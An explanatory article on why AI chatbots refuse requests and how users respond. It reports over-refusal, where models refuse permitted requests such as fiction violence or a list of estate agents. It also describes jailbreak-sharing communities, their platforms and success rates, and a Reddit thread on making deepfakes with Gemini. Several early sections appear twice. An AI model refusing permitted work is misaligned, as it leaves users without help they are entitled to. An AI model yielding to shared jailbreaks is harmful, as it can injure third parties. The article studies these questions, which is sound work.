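# How users adapt when AI systems refuse, and what their workarounds reveal

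## What a refusal is and what a user can do next

Developers design AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to turn down some requests. A chatbot that gave out strangers' home addresses or helped someone plan an attack would do harm, so the companies build in restrictions, known as safeguards. A refusal is a reply in which an AI system declines to do what the user asked, either openly or by changing the subject.

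AI systems also refuse requests with harmless purposes. Suppose a novelist gives a chatbot a chapter of her crime novel and asks it to make the murder more vivid. The chatbot replies that it can't help with violent content. She can reword the request and explain that the scene is fiction. She can also look up how other writers got chatbots to help with such scenes, write the scene herself, complain to the company, or try a rival chatbot. Which of these is worth her time depends on why the chatbot refused, and she can rarely learn that from its reply.

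The developer's own rules may well allow what she asked for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the ChatGPT maker's models should behave, generally prohibited extreme gore but allowed it in artistic contexts. Refusing a request that the developer's policy allows is called a mistaken refusal, or over-refusal. In two everyday examples from the document, one user wants a list of estate agents in a Texas town, and another, a balding computer science professor, asks the chatbot to make fun of him. OpenAI counted a curt "sorry" as a breach of its rules in both cases. It also conceded that its models did not yet fully follow the document, so a user can be within the rules and still be refused.

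### Where a refusal comes from

Developers build refusals into two places, one of which is the model itself. Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies, a stage called post-training. Some of the samples pair a request with a reply that declines it, and *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) describes how models learn to refuse from such examples. The paper also points out that companies keep most of this data private, so outsiders have to guess what a developer meant its model to refuse.

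Because refusal is a learned behavior, the line between what a model answers and what it refuses is imprecise. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked the company's o3 model two questions that sought the same technical information about fireworks. The model answered one in full and refused outright the other, whose wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

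The second place is a separate filter, a program that reads the user's request or the model's reply and blocks what it classes as a violation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its filter in a 2025 guide for programmers, *Handle streaming refusals*. A filter can cut off a reply partway through. Anthropic's system then sends the programmer's app a code meaning "refusal" with no message, and the programmer decides what the user will read. In the 2026 edition, Anthropic also sends the app a category and an explanation, but the app may not show them to the user.

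The novelist can see only the text on her screen. The model may have written it, or the app may have shown a stock message after a filter was triggered. The business running the app may also have given the model extra instructions that she cannot see. Asking the chatbot why it refused won't show her which of these happened, because its explanation is also generated text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and sorted the reasons given for refusing. In 70% of the refusals, the reason was that the request was wrong or harmful, and in only 6% it was the company's rules, although company training lay behind both. In a further 2% of all cases, a filter blocked the exchange and the model gave no reply.

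A user can sometimes get past a model's refusal by adding context, but explaining doesn't work on a filter. Under Anthropic's 2025 guide, programmers had to remove or change the refused message before continuing, so a novelist who adds "but it's fiction" may be refused again if the app has left that message in the conversation.

### Kinds of refusal

In a hard refusal, the system declines outright. In a soft refusal, it steers the conversation elsewhere without admitting that it has declined. For example, the novelist asks for a murder scene and receives a paragraph about the detective's grief. Li and colleagues found that 90% of the refusals they collected were explicit, but their requests were all harmful, so the figure may not hold for borderline requests like the novelist's.

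Partial compliance lies between refusing and answering: the chatbot gives general information but leaves out details that someone could misuse. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a reply that looks cooperative and contains no refusal phrase, and people in the study minded it far less than a flat no. But it makes it harder for users to work out what happened. If the chatbot returns a bland murder scene, the novelist may conclude that it writes badly, when a restriction shaped the text.

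Researchers disagree about what counts as a refusal. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any failure, open or not, to engage with a request in a way that meets the expectations of the situation. Li and colleagues consider only whether the reply completed the task. The bland scene could count as a refusal under the first definition and as compliance under the second, so refusal rates from different studies are hard to compare. The meaning of "partial compliance" also varies. Li and colleagues use it for a reply that completes part of the task, which they found in 4% of cases.

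Some refusals have nothing to do with safety. A chatbot may decline because it has no access to a file or because nobody could know the answer. Von Recum and colleagues separate these "cannot" refusals from "should not" refusals and note that most earlier classifications covered only the latter. The stock phrase "I can't help with that" fits both, so it doesn't show the user whether rewording the request could help. Rewording may overcome a mistaken "should not" refusal, but it won't give the chatbot access to a missing file.

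### Two errors that pull against each other

A safeguard can fail by refusing what it should allow or by allowing what it should refuse, and reducing one kind of failure tends to increase the other. In an invented example, a filter gives every request a risk score and blocks those above a cut-off. It receives 1,000 requests for violent scenes from writers and 10 from people who mean harm. If it blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, it stops 9 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. To block the tenth harmful request, the developer has to lower the cut-off, which also blocks every writer's request that scores as high. Raising the cut-off blocks fewer writers but lets more harmful requests through.

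The example also shows that a fairly accurate filter can produce mostly mistaken refusals, simply because harmless users are so much more numerous.

The two groups overlap because they often type the same words. Yuan and colleagues treat biology as the hard case because most high-risk questions in the field are dual-use, so a student and a would-be attacker could both have reason to ask them. If a model can only answer or refuse, its developer must either turn away many students or risk giving out dangerous detail.

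The developer can ease this dilemma in two ways. It can gather more evidence about who is asking and why, which moves the groups' scores apart. It can also give everyone in the overlap an answer that is useful to the student and of little use to the attacker, instead of either helping fully or refusing.

### From flat refusals to partial answers

In August 2025, OpenAI adopted a training method that Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions. It judges whether the model's reply is acceptable, whereas earlier training judged the user's request. OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match, and the test became whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For instance, a user who asks how car thieves operate may get a broad overview of well-known methods.

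During training, each reply to a safety-related request receives two scores between 0 and 1, *s* for keeping to the safety policy and *h* for helpfulness. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A complete answer full of dangerous detail has a safety score (*s*) of 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare "I can't help with that" has a perfect *s* but a helpfulness score (*h*) close to 0, so it gets almost no reward. A general answer that stays within policy might have an *h* of 0.6 and an *s* of 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training pushes the model towards such answers. A refusal can still score well if it gives reasons and offers a real alternative. The model should still refuse users who state a harmful purpose.

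To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They judged the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's reply more helpful in 30%. This is decent evidence that a developer can make replies more helpful without making them less safe. I put less weight on the paper's automatic grading, because its scale gave hard refusals the lowest helpfulness mark by definition.

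## What a refusal is and what a user can do next

A refusal is a reply in which an AI system declines to do what the user asked, openly or by changing the subject. The companies that develop chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude build in restrictions, known as safeguards, to keep them from doing harm, such as by giving out a stranger's home address or helping someone plan an attack.

AI systems also refuse requests from people with harmless purposes. Suppose a novelist pastes a chapter of a crime novel into a chatbot and asks for a more vivid version of the murder. The chatbot replies that it can't help with violent content. She can reword the request and explain that the scene is fiction. She can also look up how other writers got chatbots to help with such scenes, write the scene herself, complain to the company, or try another chatbot. Which of these is worth her time depends on why the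 chatbot refused, and refusals rarely include the reason.

The developer's rules may well allow what the user asked for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the ChatGPT maker's public description of how its models should behave, generally prohibited extreme gore but allowed it in artistic contexts. A mistaken refusal, or over-refusal, is one in which a system refuses something its developer's policy allows. The document's everyday examples included a user who wants a list of estate agents in a Texas town and a balding computer science professor who asks the chatbot to make fun of him. In both cases, OpenAI counted a curt "sorry" as a breach of its rules. It also conceded that its models did not yet fully follow the document, so they may refuse requests that the rules allow.

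### Where a refusal comes from

The model itself is one of two places where developers install refusals. Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its replies, a stage called post-training. Some of the samples pair a request with a reply that declines it, and *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) attributes models' refusals to these samples. The paper also notes that companies keep most of the data private, so outsiders have to guess what a developer meant its model to refuse.

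Refusal is a learned habit, so the line between what a model answers and what it refuses is imprecise. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked the company's o3 model two questions that sought exactly the same technical information about fireworks. The model fully answered one and flatly refused the other, which sounded a little more suspicious.

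The other place is a separate filter, a program that reads the user's request or the model's reply and blocks what it classes as a violation. *Handle streaming refusals*, a 2025 guide for programmers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a filter that can cut off a reply partway through. Anthropic's system then sends the programmer's app a code meaning "refusal" with no message, and the programmer decides what the user will read. In the 2026 edition, the system also sends a category and an explanation, but these go to the app too, which may not pass them on.

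The novelist sees only the text on her screen. The model may have written it, or the app may have shown a stock message after a filter blocked the exchange. The business running the app may also have given the model extra instructions that she cannot see. Asking the chatbot why it refused won't tell her which of these happened, because its explanation is also generated text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the reasons the models gave for refusing. In 70% of refusals, the stated reason was that the request was wrong or harmful, and in only 6% was it the company's rules, although company training lay behind both. In another 2% of all cases, a filter blocked the exchange and the model gave no reply.

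A user can sometimes persuade a model to help by adding context, but can't persuade a filter. Anthropic's 2025 guide required programmers to remove or change the refused message before continuing, so a novelist who adds "but it's fiction" may be refused again if the app has left that message in the conversation.

### Kinds of refusal

In a hard refusal, the system declines outright. In a soft refusal, it steers the conversation elsewhere without stating that it has declined. For example, a novelist who asks for a murder scene might receive a paragraph about the detective's grief. Li and colleagues found that 90% of the refusals they collected were explicit, but these were all responses to harmful requests, so the figure may not hold for borderline requests like the novelist's.

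Partial compliance means giving general information but leaving out details that someone could misuse. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a reply that looks cooperative and contains no refusal phrase, and people in the study minded it far less than an outright refusal. But users may not realize that anything was withheld. If the chatbot returns a bland murder scene, the novelist may conclude that it writes badly, when a restriction actually made the scene bland.

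Researchers disagree about what counts as a refusal. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes any failure, open or not, to engage with a request in a way that meets the expectations of the situation. Li and colleagues consider only whether the reply delivered the task. The bland scene could be a refusal under the first definition and compliance under the second, so refusal rates from different studies are hard to compare. The term "partial compliance" also varies in meaning. Li and colleagues use it for replies that complete part of the task, which they found in 4% of cases.

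A chatbot may refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as having no access to a file or being asked something nobody could know. Von Recum and colleagues distinguish these "cannot" refusals from "should not" refusals and note that less research exists on the "cannot" kind. The stock phrase "I can't help with that" fits both, so a user may not know whether to rephrase the request. Rephrasing may overcome a mistaken "should not" refusal, but it won't give the chatbot access to a missing file.

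### Two errors that pull against each other

A safeguard can refuse harmless requests or allow harmful ones, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose a filter gives every request a risk score and blocks those above a cut-off. In this invented example, it receives 1,000 requests for violent scenes from writers and 10 from people who mean harm. If it catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones, it stops 9 people who mean harm and 50 writers. To catch the tenth, the developer has to lower the cut-off, which also blocks every writer whose request scores at least as high. Raising the cut-off would block fewer writers but let through more of the people who mean harm.

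The example also shows that a fairly accurate filter can produce mostly mistaken refusals, simply because harmless users are so much more numerous.

The two groups often type the same words. Yuan and colleagues treat biology as the hard case because most high-risk biology questions are dual-use, meaning that the same question could serve honest research or an attack. A developer whose model can only answer or refuse must either turn away many students or risk giving out dangerous detail.

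The developer can reduce this tradeoff in two ways. It can gather more evidence about who is asking and why, which moves the groups' scores apart. Or, instead of either answering in full or refusing, it can give everyone in the overlap an answer that is useful to a student but of little use to an attacker.

### From flat refusals to partial answers

In August 2025, OpenAI turned to partial answers, using a training method that Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions. Training now focuses on the model's reply instead of on whether the user's request is acceptable. OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match, making the test whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For instance, a user who asks how car thieves operate may get a broad overview of well-known methods.

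During training, each reply to a safety-related request receives two scores between 0 and 1, *s* for keeping to the safety policy and *h* for helpfulness. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A complete answer full of dangerous detail has a safety score (*s*) of 0, so its reward is 0 however useful it is. A bare "I can't help with that" has a perfect *s*, but its helpfulness score (*h*) is close to 0, so its reward is too. A general answer that stays within policy might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards answers like this. A refusal can still score well if it gives reasons and offers a real alternative. Users who announce a harmful purpose should still get a refusal.

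To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They judged the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's reply more helpful in 30%. This is decent evidence that a developer can reduce one error without increasing the other. The automatic grading in the same paper deserves less weight because its scale gave hard refusals the lowest helpfulness mark by definition. The reviewers were judging replies to other people's requests, so the test didn't show whether the original users would have settled for a partial answer or tried again.

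Some researchers prefer to keep the refusal and make it more useful. The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers refusals towards explanation and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses.

OpenAI's written policy has moved towards relying on its models' judgment. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company aimed to cover every reason its models should refuse. The revision of 29 October 2026 centres on five values. It wants models to be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect human agency, and show care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) mentions a new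 section on context, covering how models should use earlier conversations to interpret what someone wants. This ought to help, for example, a novelist who has spent weeks working on a manuscript with the chatbot.

OpenAI's new rulebook may change little for her. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can alter, with firm limits where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI also admitted, as it had the year before, that its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

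### Five responses

A workaround is anything a user does to get a refused task done. The easiest one for the novelist who was refused a murder scene is to rephrase her request. Anthropic recommends this to programmers in *Handling stop reasons*, where the sample code for a refusal includes a note to consider rewording the request. OpenAI's 2025 rules barred the chatbot from asking about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, so the novelist had to volunteer that she was writing fiction. Adding true context differs from jailbreaking, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce what it is designed to refuse. But the developer, reading one message, may be unable to tell honest context from a cover story.

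If rewording fails, she can seek tips from colleagues or on a forum. Much of what she finds there will be folk theory, which is users' informal explanation of how a system they cannot inspect works. Writers may decide that the chatbot objects to one particular word, or that the company tightened the rules last week. The term entered this field from research on social media feeds. In 2016 Motahhare Eslami, who later worked on the study by Zheng and colleagues, co-published research on how Facebook users explained which posts they saw. Some believed that interacting more with a friend would bring up more of that friend's posts. People act on folk theories whether or not they are correct.

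She can also give up, and either write the scene herself or cut it. She can complain, through a feedback button or in public. Complaints do reach developers. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 document that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first version appeared, and that it was exploring ways to allow such material in age-appropriate settings.

A user can also migrate, moving some or all of her work to another model or service. She may stay with the same company. Anthropic, for example, advised programmers who met frequent refusals on two of its newer models to try an older one with different restrictions. She can also switch to a competitor or download an open-weight model, which anyone can run privately and whose parameters anyone can alter.

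When a user switches to another AI system to get a harmless murder scene written, the first developer loses some business, but society isn't harmed. With harmful requests, the problem is displacement, where someone else fulfils the refused request and the refusal moves the harm without preventing it. Displacement happens only if another source exists, the user finds it, and its answer is as good. If the alternative is worse or slower, the refusal is still partly effective.

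*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how dissatisfied people behave. Customers of a declining firm can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and protest, which he called voice. When customers leave, the firm can see from falling sales that something is wrong, but it seldom learns what. Protesting takes more effort but gives the firm the reason. After a refusal, users who move to another AI system are choosing exit, and those who complain are using voice. Giving up on the request is a smaller form of exit, since the user may keep the subscription. Users who rephrase the request do neither, because they keep using the product without complaining.

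Some of these responses are much easier for developers to detect than others. A developer that keeps conversation records can spot rephrasing as a run of similar requests after a refusal, though the developer can't tell from the records whether the user was honest. It will miss tips shared on forums unless its staff read the forums. A person who gives up looks the same as one who got what they needed and left. Migration appears at most as a decline in use, and only the people running a private model can see what happens on it. Complaints are the clearest oversight signal, meaning evidence from use that helps a developer or regulator judge whether a system is behaving as it should, but they come only from people willing to make them. Hirschman saw a further difficulty in Nigeria's state railway, where the customers who would have pressed hardest for better service were the first to switch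 to road transport.

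## How many people push past a refusal: a British survey

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, asked British adults who use chatbots whether they had ever tried to get past a refusal, and why. The survey was mainly about computer security, including whether people share passwords with chatbots, but four questions dealt with refusals.

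### The sample and the questions

In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The group closely matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week and so qualified for the main survey. Of the 1,043 who completed it, the researchers removed 137 for reasons such as failing a quality check or answering implausibly fast. That left 906 regular users, 93% of whom used ChatGPT. This sample would not include anyone who had given up on chatbots after a few refusals.

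The survey first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused to give an answer or do a task, and gave the example of a chatbot replying that it wasn't allowed to answer. It then asked people who said yes how they had noticed, whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot output something it had at first refused, and what their motive was. None of the questions contained the word "jailbreak", because people may jailbreak a chatbot without thinking of it that way.

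This wording includes both a novelist who explains that her murder scene is fiction and someone who uses an elaborate trick to get instructions for a weapon. The survey didn't cover what people had requested, how they had tried to get it or whether they had succeeded.

### Two in three

The paper reports answers to the first question from 834 people. Of these, 483 (57.9%) said a chatbot had never refused them, 186 (22.3%) said it had happened once and 165 (19.8%) several times, so 351 had met at least one refusal. Of the 338 people who answered the question about trying to get past a refusal, 107 had not tried, 114 had tried once and 117 several times, so 231 had tried at least once.

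How common this sounds depends on the group used for comparison. Grosse and Ebert give the figure as "a fourth", 28% and "nearly a third" in different places.

| Group | People | Share who had tried |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the final sample | 906 | 25% |
| People with a recorded answer on whether a chatbot had refused them | 834 | 28% |
| People who had met a refusal | 351 | 66% |
| People with a recorded answer on whether they had tried | 338 | 68% |

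Roughly two in three of the 351 people who reported a refusal had tried to get past one. These 351 are the right group for studying what people do after a refusal. The share of all users who had tried is much lower, mainly because most users reported no refusal.

Two in three is a share of people, though, and doesn't measure how often people contest a refusal. Someone who accepted nine refusals and contested the tenth counts as having tried. The answer options were also crude, with nothing between "once" and "frequently", and the paper reports "frequently" as "several times".

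The count of refusals is uncertain too. Asked how they had noticed a refusal, 199 people said the chatbot had shown its policy, 159 said it kept failing to provide what they wanted, and 47 said it had returned an error. Some of those failures and errors probably occurred because the chatbot couldn't do the task, which would make the count too high. The count also leaves out any soft refusals that people mistook for poor answers.

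### Checking the answers against chat logs

These are self-reports from 2024, and no later survey appears to have repeated the questions. Chatbots have gained many users since then. In the United States, 49% of adults now use them, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*. The Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that about a quarter of US adults used them daily. New users may be less inclined to argue with a chatbot than the regular users of 2024, and some models now give partial answers to requests they once refused.

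Chat logs can be used to check what people say they do. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two public collections of conversations covering 15 models. Because a model may answer a request once and refuse it another time, largely by chance, Kireyev could compare how often users sent another message after a refusal with how often they did so after nearly identical requests were answered. The data allowed a precise estimate for 13 combinations of model and user group. A refusal cut the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of them and had no clear effect in the other six.

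Refusals end some conversations that would otherwise have continued. The effect shrank quickly, from 17 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to 10 points for the January 2024 version, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any figure from 2024.

The logs also contain many users who push back. Among GPT-3.5 Turbo users whose conversations were mostly risky, 78% of written follow-ups to a refusal repeated or escalated the request, and only 17% used jailbreak-style tactics. Kireyev attributes this group's behavior to unusually persistent users and warns that both collections attract enthusiasts and testers. The 78% therefore can't confirm the British survey's figure of two in three, but it does show that some people do what the survey respondents described.

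### Why people try

Grosse and Ebert gave people three motives to choose from and let them pick more than one. Of the 231 who had tried, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's capabilities or limits, 121 did it for entertainment and 120 wanted the information, so each motive applied to a little over half. Grosse and Ebert report that 191 people had a single motive, but their totals only add up if 126 people named one, 65 named two and 38 named all three.

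Two more people wrote in their own reasons. One, like the novelist, had been writing a book with a gory scene. The other was sure the chatbot had misread the request and wrote, "I was doing nothing wrong". Both saw the refusal as a mistake, a reason the survey didn't list. Many of the 120 people seeking information may have felt the same, but the data don't show which of them wanted something the chatbot was right to withhold.

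Interviews give more detail about the curious and playful users. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They began with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The group included research scientists, software engineers, an artist and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm.

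Most did it mainly because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one said. Another started without planning to and lost an hour or two to trial and error. A third couldn't get a fight scene between two fictional characters, so asked for a story in which the two sat in the woods and discussed their feelings, and found it funnier than a fight would have been.

Many also worried about the technology. One wanted to show the public that the safeguards would fail against a clever opponent, so that nobody would trust the companies' assurances too much. Others hoped for a job in the field or for attention on social media.

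None of the interviewees wanted to do harm, by their own account. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to admit to crimes in an interview, and they deliberately studied people who shared their methods openly. Their findings explain what draws enthusiasts to the activity but can't show how common malice is among people who keep quiet about it.

### Who tries

In the British survey, 168 of 520 men (32%) had tried to get past a refusal, compared with 60 of 380 women (16%). Grosse and Ebert don't report how many men and women had met a refusal, so it is unclear whether women were less inclined to push back or just met fewer refusals. Men of all ages were more likely than women to use chatbots out of curiosity or for entertainment, which may have led to more refusals.

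People who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots were also more likely to have tried to push past a refusal. Very recent and very long-standing users tried more often than those in between. Age made no significant difference after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

They then put the traits into a regression, which estimates how much each one matters while holding the others constant. No trait predicted who would try, and the model's overall result could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.3). This is hard to reconcile with the large gap between men and women. Grosse and Ebert suggest that overlap between traits may have blurred the results, since people who were confident with technology in general tended to be confident with chatbots too. The questionnaire may also have missed the most important factor. The kind of request seems a likely candidate,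 since someone who asks only for recipes has little occasion to test a safeguard. For developers, these traits are a poor guide to which users will push.

### Is it jailbreaking?

Grosse and Ebert set out to measure jailbreaking as a security problem, but they ask whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most cases better. When Inie and colleagues asked enthusiasts in interviews what they called the activity, six said "prompt engineering", four said "red teaming" (a security term for testing a system by attacking it) and only two said "jailbreaking".

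The label affects what a developer does next. The developer should block these people more firmly if most are attackers, but if most are curious or trying to correct a mistake, firmer blocking mainly adds to the mistaken refusals. Grosse and Ebert suggest that some attempts may not need a strict defense, and that a developer could offer an experimental mode with looser restrictions.

But people who mean no harm can still cause it, as Grosse and Ebert also point out. Suppose a bored employee tries to get the company chatbot to reveal a colleague's salary. If the chatbot can read the payroll files and the attempt works, the salary leaks even though the employee meant no harm. The survey suggests that chatbots are fairly often given this kind of access. Of the people who used chatbots at work, 24% had connected one to other programs, such as office software, a calendar or email. The paper doesn't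 report how many of them had also tried to get past a refusal, so the size of this risk is unknown.

They recommend that workplaces limit what each employee can reach through the chatbot, and perhaps not use one at all where a leak would be serious. Unlike stricter refusals, limiting access doesn't require judging from a message whether its author is playing, because if the chatbot can't open the payroll files, no prompt can make it reveal them.

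### How tips spread

The British survey didn't cover where people learned what to try. Most probably worked it out alone or asked someone they knew. BetaNews' *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources* describes an American survey about chatbot skills in general, in which 46% of respondents experimented with their prompts, 27% consulted friends, colleagues or classmates, and 21% used online tutorials.

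Enthusiasts have more organized ways of sharing. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed swapped screenshots and ideas on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and one compared it to improv, with everyone reworking the same idea. Few kept orderly records, so some gathered examples into blog posts that others could build on. Professional testers and the companies whose models were under attack learned from these posts.

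From early 2023 to 2024, users shared jailbreak prompts on a website called JailbreakChat. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes how submitted prompts went online after a brief check and other users voted them up or down according to whether they worked. The most popular appeared at the top, so a newcomer could copy one without understanding it. The site's creator also sent a newsletter to several thousand followers. Fortune (2023) found that the wider jailbreaking community included tech workers and university professors as well as anonymous Reddit users.

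*Do Anything Now* (2023) traced jailbreak prompts across platforms and found that they usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached dedicated websites an average of 23 days later. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to post it publicly, to avoid detection.

Most jailbreak tips shared online are not much use. When *PrompTrend* (2025) tested jailbreaks collected from online communities, those from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from the code-sharing site GitHub 1.3%. Even a low success rate is a concern when many people try many tips, and one that works can spread quickly.

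Sharing tips can also harm other people. In December 2025, *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) reported on a WIRED investigation into a Reddit thread where people traded ways to make Google's Gemini alter photos of clothed women. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked others to remove her clothes. A fake picture of someone who never agreed to it falls outside the defense an interviewee gave in the study by Inie and colleagues, that a rude reply does no real damage if only the person who provoked it sees it.

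The same month, Reddit banned its ChatGPT jailbreaking forum for breaking the site's rules. Users cited by PiunikaWeb (2025) said the ban came without warning. A ban makes tips harder for casual users to find, but it also closes a place where developers could read them. The most committed members can move to Discord, where *PrompTrend* first recorded 43% of the jailbreaks it tracked.

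## What users believe about hidden rules: creative users on Reddit

People who use AI to write fiction or make art have many chances to run into refusals, because both often involve violence, sex or other people's characters. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what AI companies tell these users about their rules and what the users believe about the rules they can't see.

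### What the policies leave out

In late 2024, Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago collected the policies of 14 AI tools run by US companies. Seven, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, produced both text and images, five produced only images, and two produced only text. The researchers left out Character.AI, a role-playing service whose users have their own folk theories.

All 14 companies banned attempts to get around the restrictions. Thirteen prohibited harmful material, misleading material, sexual or violent material, and material that violates privacy or copyright. Twelve made users responsible for what they asked for and how they used the results.

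They disclosed much less about enforcement. Seven mentioned automated filters and five mentioned human reviewers, mostly without details. In the guidelines for its image generator, Firefly, Adobe promised only to "use available technologies, vendors, or processes". Some image tools block requests that contain certain words, but none has a public list of those words.

A user who thinks a refusal is a mistake has few ways to contest it. Five companies described a way to appeal without legal action, but most of these appeals were for restricted accounts and wouldn't help a novelist who had only had a murder scene refused. Only three invited feedback on a questionable block. Six companies had a channel for copyright complaints about output that a tool should have blocked, and five had one for other problems with such output. DreamStudio, another image generator, told users who disliked a blurred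 image to try a different prompt, which leaves them to find the rule by trial and error.

The researchers searched the companies' sites by hand and may have missed a page. But if trained researchers overlooked it, an ordinary user probably would too.

### What creative users reported

Gao and colleagues then searched seven Reddit forums in October 2024, each devoted to one AI company's tool, for 16 words such as "censor", "ban" and "refuse". They found 5,185 posts and discarded the irrelevant ones by hand, which left 1,123 posts about restrictions on creative work, with 33,465 comments. From these they drew a random sample of 130 posts and 3,839 comments, which covered ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot's image generator, Gemini, Midjourney and Perplexity. One researcher drafted a set of themes from 30 of the posts, and three researchers then labeled the whole sample, with at least two of them reading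 each post. They found no new themes in the second half.

This method captures the range of complaints well but doesn't reliably show how common they are. Searching for "censor" and "ban" favors people with a grievance, and a writer whose tool produced the murder scene on the first request has little reason to post. The paper also counts tools rather than people, so "five of six tools" means that a complaint came up for five tools, regardless of how many users made it.

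Users of all six tools shared examples of safeguards blocking requests for things like pornography, scams or hate speech. Users of three of the tools said they were glad of this. One was relieved that ChatGPT's image generator wouldn't make fake photos that could pass as evidence of adultery. Nobody can tell from these posts how many harmful requests got through, because people choose which attempts to share.

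Users of five of the six tools complained that harmless requests were blocked. One user asked ChatGPT's image generator for a portrait and blamed the word "headshot" for the refusal. Users also complained that five of the tools were inconsistent. Copilot blocked a picture of Batman and Catwoman getting married, then accepted one of Nightwing and Starfire, two other characters from the same comics publisher. Users of all six tools complained that the tool ignored context and treated the violence or sex in horror, romance or history as if it were real. One pointed out that a medieval story will probably contain fighting.

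Gao and colleagues found that these blocks often broadly matched the written rules, so many may not strictly have been mistaken refusals. The users were arguing that the rules should bend for fiction. A developer can fix a mistaken refusal by making the tool follow the policy more accurately, but resolving this complaint would require changing the policy.

After a refusal, many users experimented. One described redoing a message ten times to find the word that had triggered the filter, which used up a limited allowance of messages. Others asked the chatbot to explain itself or tried to jailbreak it. Some appealed, including one person who waited five months for OpenAI to restore an account and a Midjourney user who got an automated reply pointing back to the rules. Another Midjourney user didn't contact support because it took too much time and effort.

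One former user of ChatGPT's image generator had received so many warnings that they would not try ideas for fear of getting another. Eventually they stopped using the tool. A developer counting refusals would see fewer and could mistake this for an improvement.

### Six theories

With so little information, users made up folk theories. Five of the six in the table appear in the posts that Gao and colleagues read. The sixth, that a company secretly swaps one model for another, comes from ChatGPT subscribers, whose complaints appear in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

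| Theory | What a user said or believed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words trigger a refusal | "Headshot" blocks a portrait | Gao and colleagues |
| A separate censor makes the decision | ChatGPT doesn't know why the content policy "kicked in" and invents a reason | Gao and colleagues |
| The company secretly changes the model | The menu for choosing a model is "basically UI theater" | TechRadar |
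| Refusals count against the account | Each bad prompt adds to a hidden "ban" counter | Gao and colleagues |
| The company serves its own interests | Developers' "personal bias" explains why some famous names are off limits | Gao and colleagues |
| Refusals are partly luck | Image generation is "an RNG game", after the random number generators in video games | Gao and colleagues |

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study how laypeople form theories about chatbots in general. Participants interpreted terms like "machine learning", drew conclusions from using chatbots and compared them to familiar objects. Their theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what the chatbot is like and what it ought to do, and these theories shaped how they used it. The findings help explain how a theory about refusals might form, but they aren't evidence for any row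 of the table.

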